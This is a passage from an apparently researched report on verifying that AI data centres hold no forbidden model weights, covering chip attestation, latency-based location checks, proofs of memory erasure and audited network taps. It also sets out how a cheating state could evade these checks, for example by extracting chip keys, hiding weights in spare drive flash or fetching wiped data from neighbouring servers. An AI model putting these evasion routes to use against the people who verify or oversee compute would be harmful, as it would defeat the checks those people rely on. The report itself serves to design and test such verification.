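In either case, a quick and correct answer shows that certain data is in the memory, but not that the forbidden weights are absent, which is what a verifier of separation wants to know. The verifier could instead challenge the machine about an approved model. If that model's weights took up 70 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory, regular proof that they were still there would leave at most 10 GB for anything else, and the chip could keep working. But the verifier would need to know the approved weights to check the answers, or trust someone who did. The method would also fail if the machine could recreate the data on demand instead of storing it.

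### How a chip signs a statement about itself

Attestation asks for more trust than a timed challenge and gives more specific information. It works in four steps.

1. During manufacture, the maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and settings that it loads. Engineers call this a measurement.
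3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the measurement together with that number. Including the number stops the owner from replaying an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

Nvidia uses the same basic steps in its commercial monitoring service. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), every Nvidia data-centre GPU receives a certificate at the factory. Software on the server collects readings such as temperature, power use, configuration and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers, which check them.

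Attestation usually goes with confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The machine's administrator can start or stop the program but is not supposed to be able to read or change it. Without this protection, an owner could load approved software, obtain a signed statement and then alter the software while it ran.

An ordinary measurement covers the software but not the weights it has loaded. To include them, the approved software would have to hash each model when loading it and add the hash to the signed statement. Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for evaluations, so that a government can confirm that the model it tested is the one a developer has deployed.

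To check separation, the verifier wants a statement that certain weights are not on the hardware. A list of forbidden hashes would miss slightly altered copies, so the software would have to refuse every model except those on an approved list. A signature over that software would then amount to a statement that the machine can't run any other model, and the prover would not have to reveal its weights or admit an inspector. This is the most direct evidence about loaded weights that any remote method could provide. It would lapse whenever the owner restarted the machine with other software, so the verifier would have to request a new signature often and treat a missing reply as a warning.

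### The owner and the maker

All of this depends on the key staying secret, but in a dispute between states the prover holds the chip. The prover can open the server, attach instruments to the wiring and practise on as many spare chips as it likes. If it extracts the key, it can use an ordinary computer to sign any report the verifier wants to see.

Confidential computing was meant to address a milder danger, by protecting a customer who rents a server against a dishonest or hacked cloud company. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the attacks its version must withstand. Researchers have recently published practical, low-cost ways to break this kind of protection, including Nvidia's.

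The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, which decides which keys are genuine. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own governments. If China wanted to verify American data centres full of Nvidia chips, the US government could order Nvidia to certify false keys. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

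An American verifier might have more confidence in Nvidia chips inside China, because the prover does not control the maker. But the prover would still physically hold the chips, and it might reject the arrangement. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a secret way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denied.

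Attestation is therefore more useful against a company than against a state. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider has no physical access to them, and one that owns its chips may lack a laboratory that can extract keys. A company that cheated would also risk prosecution. These obstacles would not stop a government that had decided to cheat.

### Locating a chip by its delay

Verifiers can also use a chip's key to estimate where it is. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with its signed identity. If the reply arrives after a time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

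$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there within 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 400 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without moving its cryptographic key to another machine. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further, but usually to a region rather than a building.

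According to Transformer, the method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that software would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That argument is sensible for smugglers, but a state that had found one reliable way to extract keys could probably repeat it thousands of times.

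A chip's location is only indirect evidence of separation, because a chip that has never moved may be running a forbidden model whose weights were copied to it. Location checks help more in testing the claim that no undeclared machines exist. A chip that keeps replying from its declared site has not been moved to a hidden one, and if thousands stop replying in the same month, the verifier knows how many to ask about.

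### Location checks at the end of 2026

In the United States, such checks were close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

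The bill would let chipmakers comply through site inspections or sworn statements instead of chips that send signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. The signal method is the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that it was also the cheapest. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

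On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, though no law yet required this. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. Nvidia will still inspect customers' sites in person, so it does not treat the software as a substitute.

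TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program is open source and can only read data from the server, not change anything. It runs on H100s but provides attestation only for Nvidia's two newer generations of chips. Nvidia has not said when the new rule takes effect or exactly how it will confirm locations during government audits.

The rule works because customers want Nvidia's chips and may lose access to them if they refuse. Nvidia has no such influence over a government that makes its own chips or already has enough of them, and that government could remove the program.

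Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Unlike a location check, a licence check could stop a diverted chip from working. It would also give the United States some power to switch off chips in other countries, which is close to the kind of control China's regulator asked Nvidia about.

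## Proving that a machine's memory has been wiped

A verifier who does not trust the keys inside the prover's chips can instead have the prover fill a machine's whole memory with the verifier's data, which leaves no room for a model's weights. Computer scientists call a demonstration of this a proof of secure erasure. Monfared and colleagues' residence test was similar but filled only part of one chip's memory. A full wipe is the most direct test that declared hardware holds no forbidden weights, because the verifier needs neither a copy of those weights nor trust in the chip's maker.

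The method comes from research on small internet-connected devices, such as sensors, which malware can easily infect. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace it to a protocol that Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced in 2010. The verifier sends a device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device returns a keyed hash of all the data, using the last bits to arrive as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device can't start the calculation early and discard data as it comes in. Gil-Pons and colleagues implemented seven erasure protocols on three devices and found them practical, although slow devices could take several seconds. The largest device had 440 KB of memory, and an AI server has millions of times as much.

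Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish erasure, in the limited sense used in this research, from data destruction, which has to withstand forensic tools. After an ordinary wipe, a laboratory with physical access to the device might recover traces of the old data. Such traces hardly matter for separation, because a prover that wants its weights back can fetch a hidden copy.

In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design tried the method on Nvidia H200s, which are AI chips similar to H100s but with more memory, and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. The company's *Memory Wipes* describes the experiments.

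### Filling a memory from a short seed

The simplest way to fill a memory is to send it random data, but this is slow for a large system. Amodo Design estimates that one rack has 500 TB of memory, including its disks, which would take two to three hours to fill over a 400-gigabit link. The company therefore had the machine generate the data itself, in four steps.

1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
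2. From the seed, the machine computes a long series of 32-byte values, called labels, and writes one to each memory location until it runs out of space.
3. The verifier picks a location at random, and the machine must return the label from that location before a deadline.
4. The verifier repeats this many times and compares each answer with its own calculation.

A cheat could try to keep only the seed, delete the labels and compute each one again when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, the protocol makes the labels depend on one another. The label of location $n$ is

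$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function that the seed selects, the sign $\|$ means joining pieces of data end to end, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the "parents" of $n$, the points whose labels it depends on. A point with no parents gets the label $H(n)$. Nobody can compute a label without first computing every label it depends on.

The pattern of dependencies, called a graph, affects how easy it is to cheat. If each label depended only on the one before it, a cheat could keep every tenth label, free 90% of the memory, and rebuild any missing label with at most nine hashes. A modern processor can do that in less than a microsecond.

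Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a graph that rules out such shortcuts. Suppose the machine has to store $\mu$ labels, and a cheat keeps only $k$. Whichever $k$ the cheat chooses, at least $\mu - k$ of the labels that the verifier may ask for will each take at least $\gamma$ hashes to rebuild. A cheat has to compute these hashes one after another, so extra processors don't help. The protocol is secure if

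$$q < \gamma,$$

where $q$ is the number of hashes that a cheat can compute before the deadline. The machine can also build the graph in place, overwriting old labels with new ones, so the procedure itself needs very little spare memory.

Earlier graphs would not have worked for AI hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues describe a 2011 design in which the number of hashes grows with the square of the memory's size. A memory of 130 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) holds about 4.4 billion labels, and the square of that is $1.9 \times 10^{19}$. The processor Amodo tested would need roughly 15,000 years to compute that many hashes. A 2014 design was much faster but could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would leave 77.5 GB of an H100's 80 GB unaccounted for.

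### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

Most of the labels that a machine computes in Bursuc and colleagues' protocol do not stay in memory. They are intermediate results that make the final labels hard to rebuild, and Amodo calls them scaffolding. If the machine uses a single graph to fill 130 GiB, it has to compute about 2,084 labels for every one that it keeps. Amodo measured a rate of 40.9 million hashes per second on the server's main processor, so the job would take

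$$\frac{9.1 \times 10^{12}\ \text{hashes}}{40.9 \times 10^{6}\ \text{hashes per second}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^5\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 61 hours.

A graph of this size gives far more protection than the verifier needs. Rebuilding one missing label would take billions of hashes, which is on the order of a minute's work, but the deadline can be much shorter than that. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which gives

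$$q = 40.9 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{-3} = 40{,}900\ \text{hashes}.$$

The threshold $\gamma$ in this kind of graph has to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. A graph with that threshold produces 65,536 labels to keep, which fill 2 MiB. To fill 130 GiB, the machine would compute 66,560 of these graphs instead of one large one. Bursuc and colleagues had already proved that separate graphs with the same threshold can be used together without losing any protection.

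Small graphs save time in two ways. First, they need less scaffolding for each stored label. Amodo's rule of thumb is that this scaffolding grows with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Going from about 2<sup>32</sup> labels to 2<sup>16</sup> halves the logarithm, which cuts the scaffolding to roughly a quarter. Second, the processor can work on many graphs at once. If 40.9 million hashes per second is the speed of a single thread (one stream of work on the processor), using 32 threads and the smaller scaffolding together would cut the 61 hours to about half an hour.

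Amodo tested the small graphs on its own hardware with 32 threads and used a threshold of 32,768 for the GPU's memory. It then scaled the results up to a compute tray, one of the flat servers that slide into the rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, and estimated a time of 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

The GPU and the main processor use different hash functions, each chosen because it runs fast on that chip. This saves time and makes it harder for either chip to cheat on the other's behalf. The main processor's function is built from AES, a standard cipher, and is not a cryptographic hash, though Amodo argues that it is unpredictable enough. Bursuc and colleagues' proof treats the hash as perfectly random, but AES only has to look random to someone who doesn't know the key, and here the prover knows it. Cryptographers should look for shortcuts before two states rely on this function.

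The margin for the main processor is also thin. Rebuilding a label takes 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 milliseconds at the measured speed, so a prover with a processor 1.6 times as fast could beat the deadline. A state that designs its own chips could probably build one. By the same rule of thumb, raising the threshold to about a million would add only about 56% to the hashing, and the prover would then need a processor more than 25 times as fast. A shorter deadline would also help. Amodo considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, because reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and a data-centre switch adds only microseconds.

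Disks are much slower to wipe than memory. Amodo filled a 1 TB solid-state drive, which would have taken about four minutes at its advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. It took about an hour and 35 minutes, because drives of this type have only a small fast section, and the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. At the same average speed, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take more than 24 hours.

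| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 40.9 million hashes per second | Measured on a server processor |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB in one graph | Calculated from the measured speed |
| Deadline of one millisecond | Assumed |
| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks | Scaled up from tests with H200s |
| About 95 minutes for a 1 TB drive | Measured on one drive |
| Over 24 hours for a GB200 system with disks | Scaled up from that drive |

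This table gives corrected wipe times. The times in the first version of Amodo's post were wrong because it left out part of the rule that the machine may store only labels that are hard to rebuild. Nobody has yet published a measured wipe of a whole GB200 tray or rack.

The 24-hour figure may be too high, since it assumes that the system can write no faster than a single drive. If the 15 TB were spread over fifteen drives like the one Amodo tested, and the system could write to all of them at once, the job would still take only 95 minutes. Amodo plans to find out whether this is possible.

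### How many questions to ask

A cheat does not have to delete every label. It could fill 95% of the memory honestly and keep something else in the remaining 5%. Each random challenge then has a 5% chance of landing on a missing label, and the chance that at least one of 90 challenges does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 0.99.$$

Bursuc and colleagues prove that if a cheating device has room for only $M'$ of the $m$ labels it should be storing, its chance of passing $r$ challenges is at most $(M'/m)^r$, plus a term too small to matter here. In their example, malware that needs 6 KB of a device's 100 KB of memory has less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection after 112 challenges.

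Halving the false share of memory roughly doubles the number of challenges the verifier needs. For a 99% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 460 challenges if 1% of the memory is false, and about 4,600 if 0.1% is. That is still few for a large fleet. Ten thousand H100s have 800 TB of memory in total, and the 1 TB model would occupy 1/800 of it. About 3,700 random challenges across the fleet, or roughly one for every three chips, would expose it with 99% probability. Spreading the file over all the chips doesn't help the prover, because the false share of the total stays the same.

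Sending 3,700 challenges one after another takes less than four seconds, at a millisecond each. Computing the correct answers takes the verifier longer, but it only has to compute the graphs it will use in its challenges. Amodo suggests doing this in advance or while the prover's machine is filling its memory. A 2 MiB graph should take about a second to compute on one thread, so preparing 90 challenges would take a minute or two.

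An honest machine may occasionally answer late or return a corrupted label. This is easier to deal with than a false alarm about past behaviour, because the prover can repeat the wipe with a new seed. But the verifier must limit the number of attempts, because a cheat with a 1% chance of passing a single attempt has almost a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten.

### What a wipe leaves behind

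The program that fills the memory has to be in memory itself, along with the operating system and drivers it depends on. If it overwrites them, the machine crashes. Ordinary operating systems also give each program virtual addresses instead of direct access to physical memory, and they may move its data to disk without the program detecting it. A program could therefore appear to have filled the memory when part of its data was on disk.

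Amodo dealt with this on the Raspberry Pi by stripping Linux down as far as possible and building the wiping program into the kernel. The program filled more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. For larger machines, Amodo expects a minimal system to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, but it doesn't yet know how small it can make the part that contains the GPU drivers.

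One GiB of unwiped memory could hold only about 0.1% of the 1 TB model, so a single server could not hide the file there, but a whole fleet might. Ten thousand H100s in servers of eight make 1,250 servers, and 1 GiB unwiped on each would total 1.3 TB, enough for the entire model in slices. In practice, the operating system and drivers would occupy much of this space. The verifier could also require an agreed copy of that software and issue challenges about its contents, as it does with the labels.

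Solid-state drives are a much larger problem. They contain more flash memory than they make available to the computer, because their controllers need spare cells to replace worn ones. Ordinary software cannot write to the spare flash, but a prover willing to reprogram the controllers could keep files in it. Amodo published estimates of how much memory a wipe would miss in each part of a GB200 system. One outside reader inferred from them that more than 100 TB would remain unwiped in every rack, assuming that Amodo's figure for the drives applies to a single tray. If the figure applies to the whole rack of 18 compute trays, only about 6 TB would remain.

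The two estimates of leftover memory are compatible. Amodo's figure of less than 1 GiB is a target for what a minimal operating system would occupy, while the figure of over 100 TB is an inference about spare flash that no operating system can reach. Either reading of the drive figure leaves room in one rack for several copies of the 1 TB model. So wiping a rack that contains disks cannot show that it is free of weights, even if the wipe takes a full day and the machine answers every challenge correctly. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists as an open question what kinds of evasion this spare flash allows. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

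### Wiping every connected machine together

All machines that can exchange data with one another have to be full at the same moment. Otherwise, the prover could wipe one disk or server at a time and move the weights to whichever one the verifier was not testing. NVIDIA describes a GB200 rack as 36 main processors and 72 GPUs that act as a single massive GPU, so it would make little sense to wipe anything smaller than a rack. Wiping a rack need not take longer than wiping one tray, because all the trays can fill their memories in parallel. But the prover cannot keep some trays working while it wipes others, unless the verifier can be sure that no data passes between the two groups.

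Older erasure protocols assumed that the device was completely isolated during the test, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues' main contribution was to relax this assumption. Their proof allows a cheating device to have an accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power, who may help it before the test and between challenges. It requires only that the accomplice be too far away to help between a challenge and its answer.

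That assumption is reasonable when a sensor's accomplice is a hacker in another city, but in a data centre the help can come from the next rack. Reading data from another server takes one or two microseconds by Cankaya's estimate, and the fastest solid-state drives respond in less than ten. A one-millisecond deadline therefore leaves time for hundreds of such reads, one after another. The prover can't rebuild a missing label in that time, but it can fetch the label from another server.

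The prover could exploit this cheaply. To keep the 1 TB model on its GPUs during a wipe, it would need only 1 TB of undeclared memory somewhere on the network to hold the labels that the model had displaced. An ordinary server with no AI chips can have that much. The prover could also move the weights to that server and copy them back after the wipe. Counting AI chips would not reveal the server, and nobody tracks ordinary memory from the factory to its owner.

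To trust the result, the verifier has to know the capacity of everything connected to the machines under test. Cankaya concludes that a full memory proves nothing unless the verifier can rule out help from other machines, either through response times or by physically disconnecting them. Someone on site can easily disconnect them by unplugging every cable except the one to the verifier until the wipe is over, but a verifier who is not in the building can't see whether this has happened.

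Bursuc and colleagues also assume that the verifier can identify the device it is testing, for instance by looking at it. A remote verifier cannot do this if inspection is refused. The one-millisecond deadline limits the device's distance only to about 100 km, because a signal in optical fibre can travel at most that far and back in the time. Without anyone or anything on site, a successful wipe would prove only that the prover had enough memory within 100 km of the verifier's equipment. To connect that memory to particular GPUs, the verifier would need cameras, seals or instruments on the cables, which puts the method at the third level of access rather than the second.

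### After the wipe

Even a perfect wipe proves only that the weights are absent at that moment. The prover could load them again within minutes. A wipe also destroys any trace of what the machine held earlier, so it can't show whether the prover was keeping its promise the day before. The wipe gives the parties a known starting point, which is useful only if they can control what enters the machine afterwards.

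One proposal is to build the racks without disks. Storage would be elsewhere in the data centre, and after each wipe the racks would reload their models from a store that held only approved weights. The racks would then have no slow drives or spare flash to wipe, and Amodo estimates that wiping the remaining memory would take 43 minutes. Amodo wants to study what such a data centre would look like. Engineers would have to redesign services that use local disks, such as those that save the state of long conversations.

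Removing the disks would also make downtime tolerable. Without them, a 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a machine's time if done daily and less than half a percent if done weekly. A weekly 25-hour wipe with the disks in place would take up about 15%.

Without disks, sending random data over the network becomes more attractive too. A 400-gigabit link would fill a rack with 30 TB of working memory in ten minutes. The verifier could generate the data from a secret seed while sending it, so it would not have to store 30 TB itself, but it would need a fast connection into the building. Cankaya expects either method to take tens of minutes for a group of racks.

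Cutting the power might be quicker still, because working memory loses its contents without electricity. But the contents can survive for a short time, especially if the chips are cold, and the verifier would have to confirm that the power had gone off. A challenge after restarting would prove the memory had been wiped only if it filled the memory again.

The verifier would keep a hash of each approved file as a commitment, and check that everything sent from the approved store to the racks matched one of these hashes. This would be the only fast route in. If all other incoming traffic had to pass through a link limited to 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 GB could enter between daily wipes, about 1% of the 1 TB model. Each wipe would erase whatever part of the model the prover had smuggled in since the last one.

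Somebody has to disconnect the store from the racks during a wipe, or the prover could keep the displaced labels on the store's disks and use them to answer the challenges. The parties also have to agree on which models to approve, and somebody would have to test each model before adding it to the list, because a hash shows only that a file is the agreed one. If the prover registered the forbidden model under the name of a harmless chatbot, the store would deliver it to the racks at full speed after every wipe.

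Modified versions of approved models are harder to keep out. When engineers adapt a model to a new task, they can often save the changes in a separate file far smaller than the model. If the forbidden model differed from an approved one by a 1 GB file of this kind, the prover would need to bring in only that file, which would take a little over two hours at 1 megabit per second. A daily wipe would delete the file, but the prover could send it again and run the forbidden model for most of the time until the next wipe.

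## Recording and limiting traffic at the data-centre boundary

After a wipe, the prover can refill its machines within minutes unless something controls the cables leading to them. If every cable passes through equipment that both sides can check, the verifier can monitor the boundary without looking inside any machine. Recording the traffic makes it hard to bring in a forbidden 1 TB file unnoticed, and limiting the data rate makes the transfer slow.

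*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a network tap that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) plans a whole verification system for two rival states around such taps. Both designs are meant to show that a data centre ran no undeclared work, and neither has separation as a goal of its own. But the second is also meant to verify that data centres run only models on an approved list, which amounts to partial separation because every other model has to stay off the chips.

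### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels in packets, which are small blocks of data, each with a header that carries addresses and other technical details. Together, the two designs would handle the question and its answer in seven steps.

1. A gateway inside the building decrypts the packets and passes them to the tap, which is between the gateway and the servers.
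2. The tap overwrites any header details that the sender could have chosen freely, and sends the packets on at fixed times. This keeps the headers and the timing from carrying hidden messages.
3. The tap computes a hash of each agreed group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate fibre. The chatbot's answer passes through the tap in the same way when it leaves.
4. The prover stores the contents of the packets, with an index of which questions and answers belong to which hash.
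5. Days or months later, the verifier picks a hash at random. The prover has to bring the matching data into a sealed audit room, where computers hash it again. If the data is missing or the hash is different, the prover has failed the challenge.
6. The audit computers run the declared model on the same question, check that it gives the same answer, and check that the model is on the approved list.
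7. The computers compare their verdicts and release a minimal statement if they agree. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the hashes they checked.

The verifier already has the hashes when it chooses which ones to challenge, so the prover can't rewrite its records to suit the choice.

If the prover brought the forbidden model in through this cable, the tap would hash it like everything else. The verifier would hold hashes that the prover could not honestly explain, and if the verifier challenged any of them, the prover would have to produce part of the file or fail the challenge. However, the tap would only record the file, not stop it from entering.

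A model already inside could also run without sending anything out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap does not directly prevent hidden work, but argue that if enough checks confirm the declared work, the prover would have had neither the time nor the spare chips for anything else. This argument is convincing for a data centre that is always busy, but much less so for one that is half idle at night.

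The storage is affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Who has to trust which device

Rival states can't easily agree on a processor that both of them trust. According to Cankaya's overview, researchers have sabotaged chips by slightly altering the chemistry of the silicon during manufacture, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

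Both designs therefore rely on parts that contain no processor. The most important is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. Either party can inspect it under a microscope.

| Device | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both can inspect them |
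| Header rewriter | Both | Each compares its output with random numbers agreed in advance |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover gets a copy of everything it sends and recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer on the hash link | Prover | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |
| Audit computers | Each side relies on its own | They release a result only if they agree |
| Fast chips for recomputation | Nobody | A small trusted device withholds the answer they should reach |

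The hash processor is the most sensitive of these devices because it belongs to the verifier but reads the prover's secrets. A splitter on its outgoing fibre lets the prover confirm that it sends only hashes. It could still leak information by sending hashes slightly early or late, so the prover's re-timer retransmits them on its own schedule.

To generate the random numbers for the headers, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the rewriter combines them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

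The overview recommends at least three sets of computers for the audit room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The room would be inside the prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are far too complicated for anyone to verify. The overview proposes that the verifier use chips it does not trust, controlled by a small, simple device that it does. The device gives the chips the question and the declared model but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so the chips have to do the calculation and cannot just repeat that answer. The device then compares the two answers. Faulty chips could still cause false alarms by getting the calculation wrong.

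### Recomputing an answer to the last bit

Recomputation is most useful if the audit computers get exactly the same numbers as the original chips. Engineers often see small differences between two runs of the same model and treat them as noise.

These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together (the batch size).

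Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences disappear once these conditions are fixed. He ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips with standard software, and repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added partial results in whatever order they finished.

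To make an answer reproducible, the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The audit computers don't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test on part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) independently reports that an ordinary processor can exactly reproduce an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for search, and found that repeated runs were identical but that in most of the software tested the results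 changed slightly with the batch size.

A prover therefore could not easily run the forbidden model and record its work as that of an approved one. Cankaya suggests that the prover also store a hash of one intermediate result from late in the calculation. Almost any difference in the weights would change that hash, even if the two models produced the same text.

The evidence is still far from covering frontier models. The 1 TB model has 250 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. Most frontier models also activate only part of the network for each word. Cankaya's program does not yet imitate this design, although he expects it could. He has tested the program only on Nvidia chips, and only for inference.

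### What 3,000 clean checks prove

The verifier does not have to recompute everything. The arithmetic is the same as for the challenges after a memory wipe: if a share $p$ of the prover's records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that $k$ random checks all come back clean is $(1-p)^k$. The verifier can rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence once this chance falls below 5%:

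$$(1-p)^k \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To bound the false share at $p = 0.1\%$, the formula gives about 3,000 clean checks. Cankaya's overview lists the same result, as well as 300 clean checks for a bound of about 1% and 10,000 for 0.03%. The number of checks does not depend on the total number of records, so a data centre that answers 17 billion requests a day needs no more checks than a small one.

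But in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the computing equals the work of 200 chips, enough to run 12 copies of the 1 TB model. To rule out even one copy running on sixteen chips, the verifier would need about 37,400 clean checks. At 3,000 checks a day, it could collect these within two weeks. This works if the prover cheats steadily, but not if it runs the model for an afternoon and then deletes it.

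The checks need little computing power. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per word would take about 30 server processors. Three could do the basic arithmetic, but imitating the rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. His most pessimistic case, with ten times as many checks and much longer conversations, would take about 2,750 processors.

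Sampling works best against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. It is deterred if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds what it hopes to gain. Later detection won't deter a state that has decided to break the agreement openly, so the verifier needs a way to slow the transfer of the weights.

### Limits on the way in and on the way out

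The audit computers can recompute an answer from the question, the model and the recorded settings, but they can't recompute the question itself, since customers may send whatever they like. Cankaya and colleagues therefore concentrate on outgoing traffic and leave restrictions on hidden incoming data to later work. For separation, however, incoming traffic matters more, because the verifier wants to keep the forbidden weights from reaching the chips.

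A limit on the data rate helps because it works whatever the data contains. The table compares loading times at several rates.

| Rate | 1 TB model | 1 GB file of changes to an approved model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 93 days |

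A link of ten megabytes per second could carry the incoming text for about 140 busy chips, because text takes up very little space. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). According to usage figures that Cankaya cites, customers send about nine tokens for each one they receive. At roughly four bytes per token, each chip therefore needs 72 kilobytes of incoming text a second. Cankaya's overview suggests putting a monitored boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, which is about the right size for such a limit. Images, video and long documents would need more bandwidth.

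The limit would apply to all the groups at once, so a prover that broke the agreement openly could load the model everywhere in 28 hours. A convertible fleet would otherwise need only a few minutes, but 28 hours still leaves a government very little time to respond. The limit also gives little protection if the forbidden model differs from an approved one by only a 1 GB file.

Limits and random checks also reinforce each other. If the prover used the whole 10-megabyte-per-second link for the forbidden file, loading would take 28 hours and every check would find a piece of it. If the prover used only 1% of the link, each check would have a 1% chance of finding a piece, but loading would take 116 days. With three checks a day, the expected number of hits is about 3.5 in both cases, and the chance of at least one hit at the slower rate is about 97%. This assumes that the audit computers can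 recognise pieces of the file, which is harder for incoming data than for outgoing data.

A rate of 1 kilobit per second is too slow for any commercial service and is more relevant as a target for leaks that bypass the cable. The overview concludes that stopping every stray signal is unrealistic, but that holding leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable. Transferring the 1 TB model at 1 kilobit per second would take 250 years, so a seal doesn't have to be perfect to keep weights from getting through.

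Limits on outgoing traffic keep weights inside a building that is allowed to hold them, and the times in the table apply to these limits too. However, the limits have to leave room for the answers sent to customers, which in Cankaya and colleagues' worst case amount to 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips. Most of that is overhead sent with each word, but even a small fraction of that rate would be enough to copy the weights out quickly.

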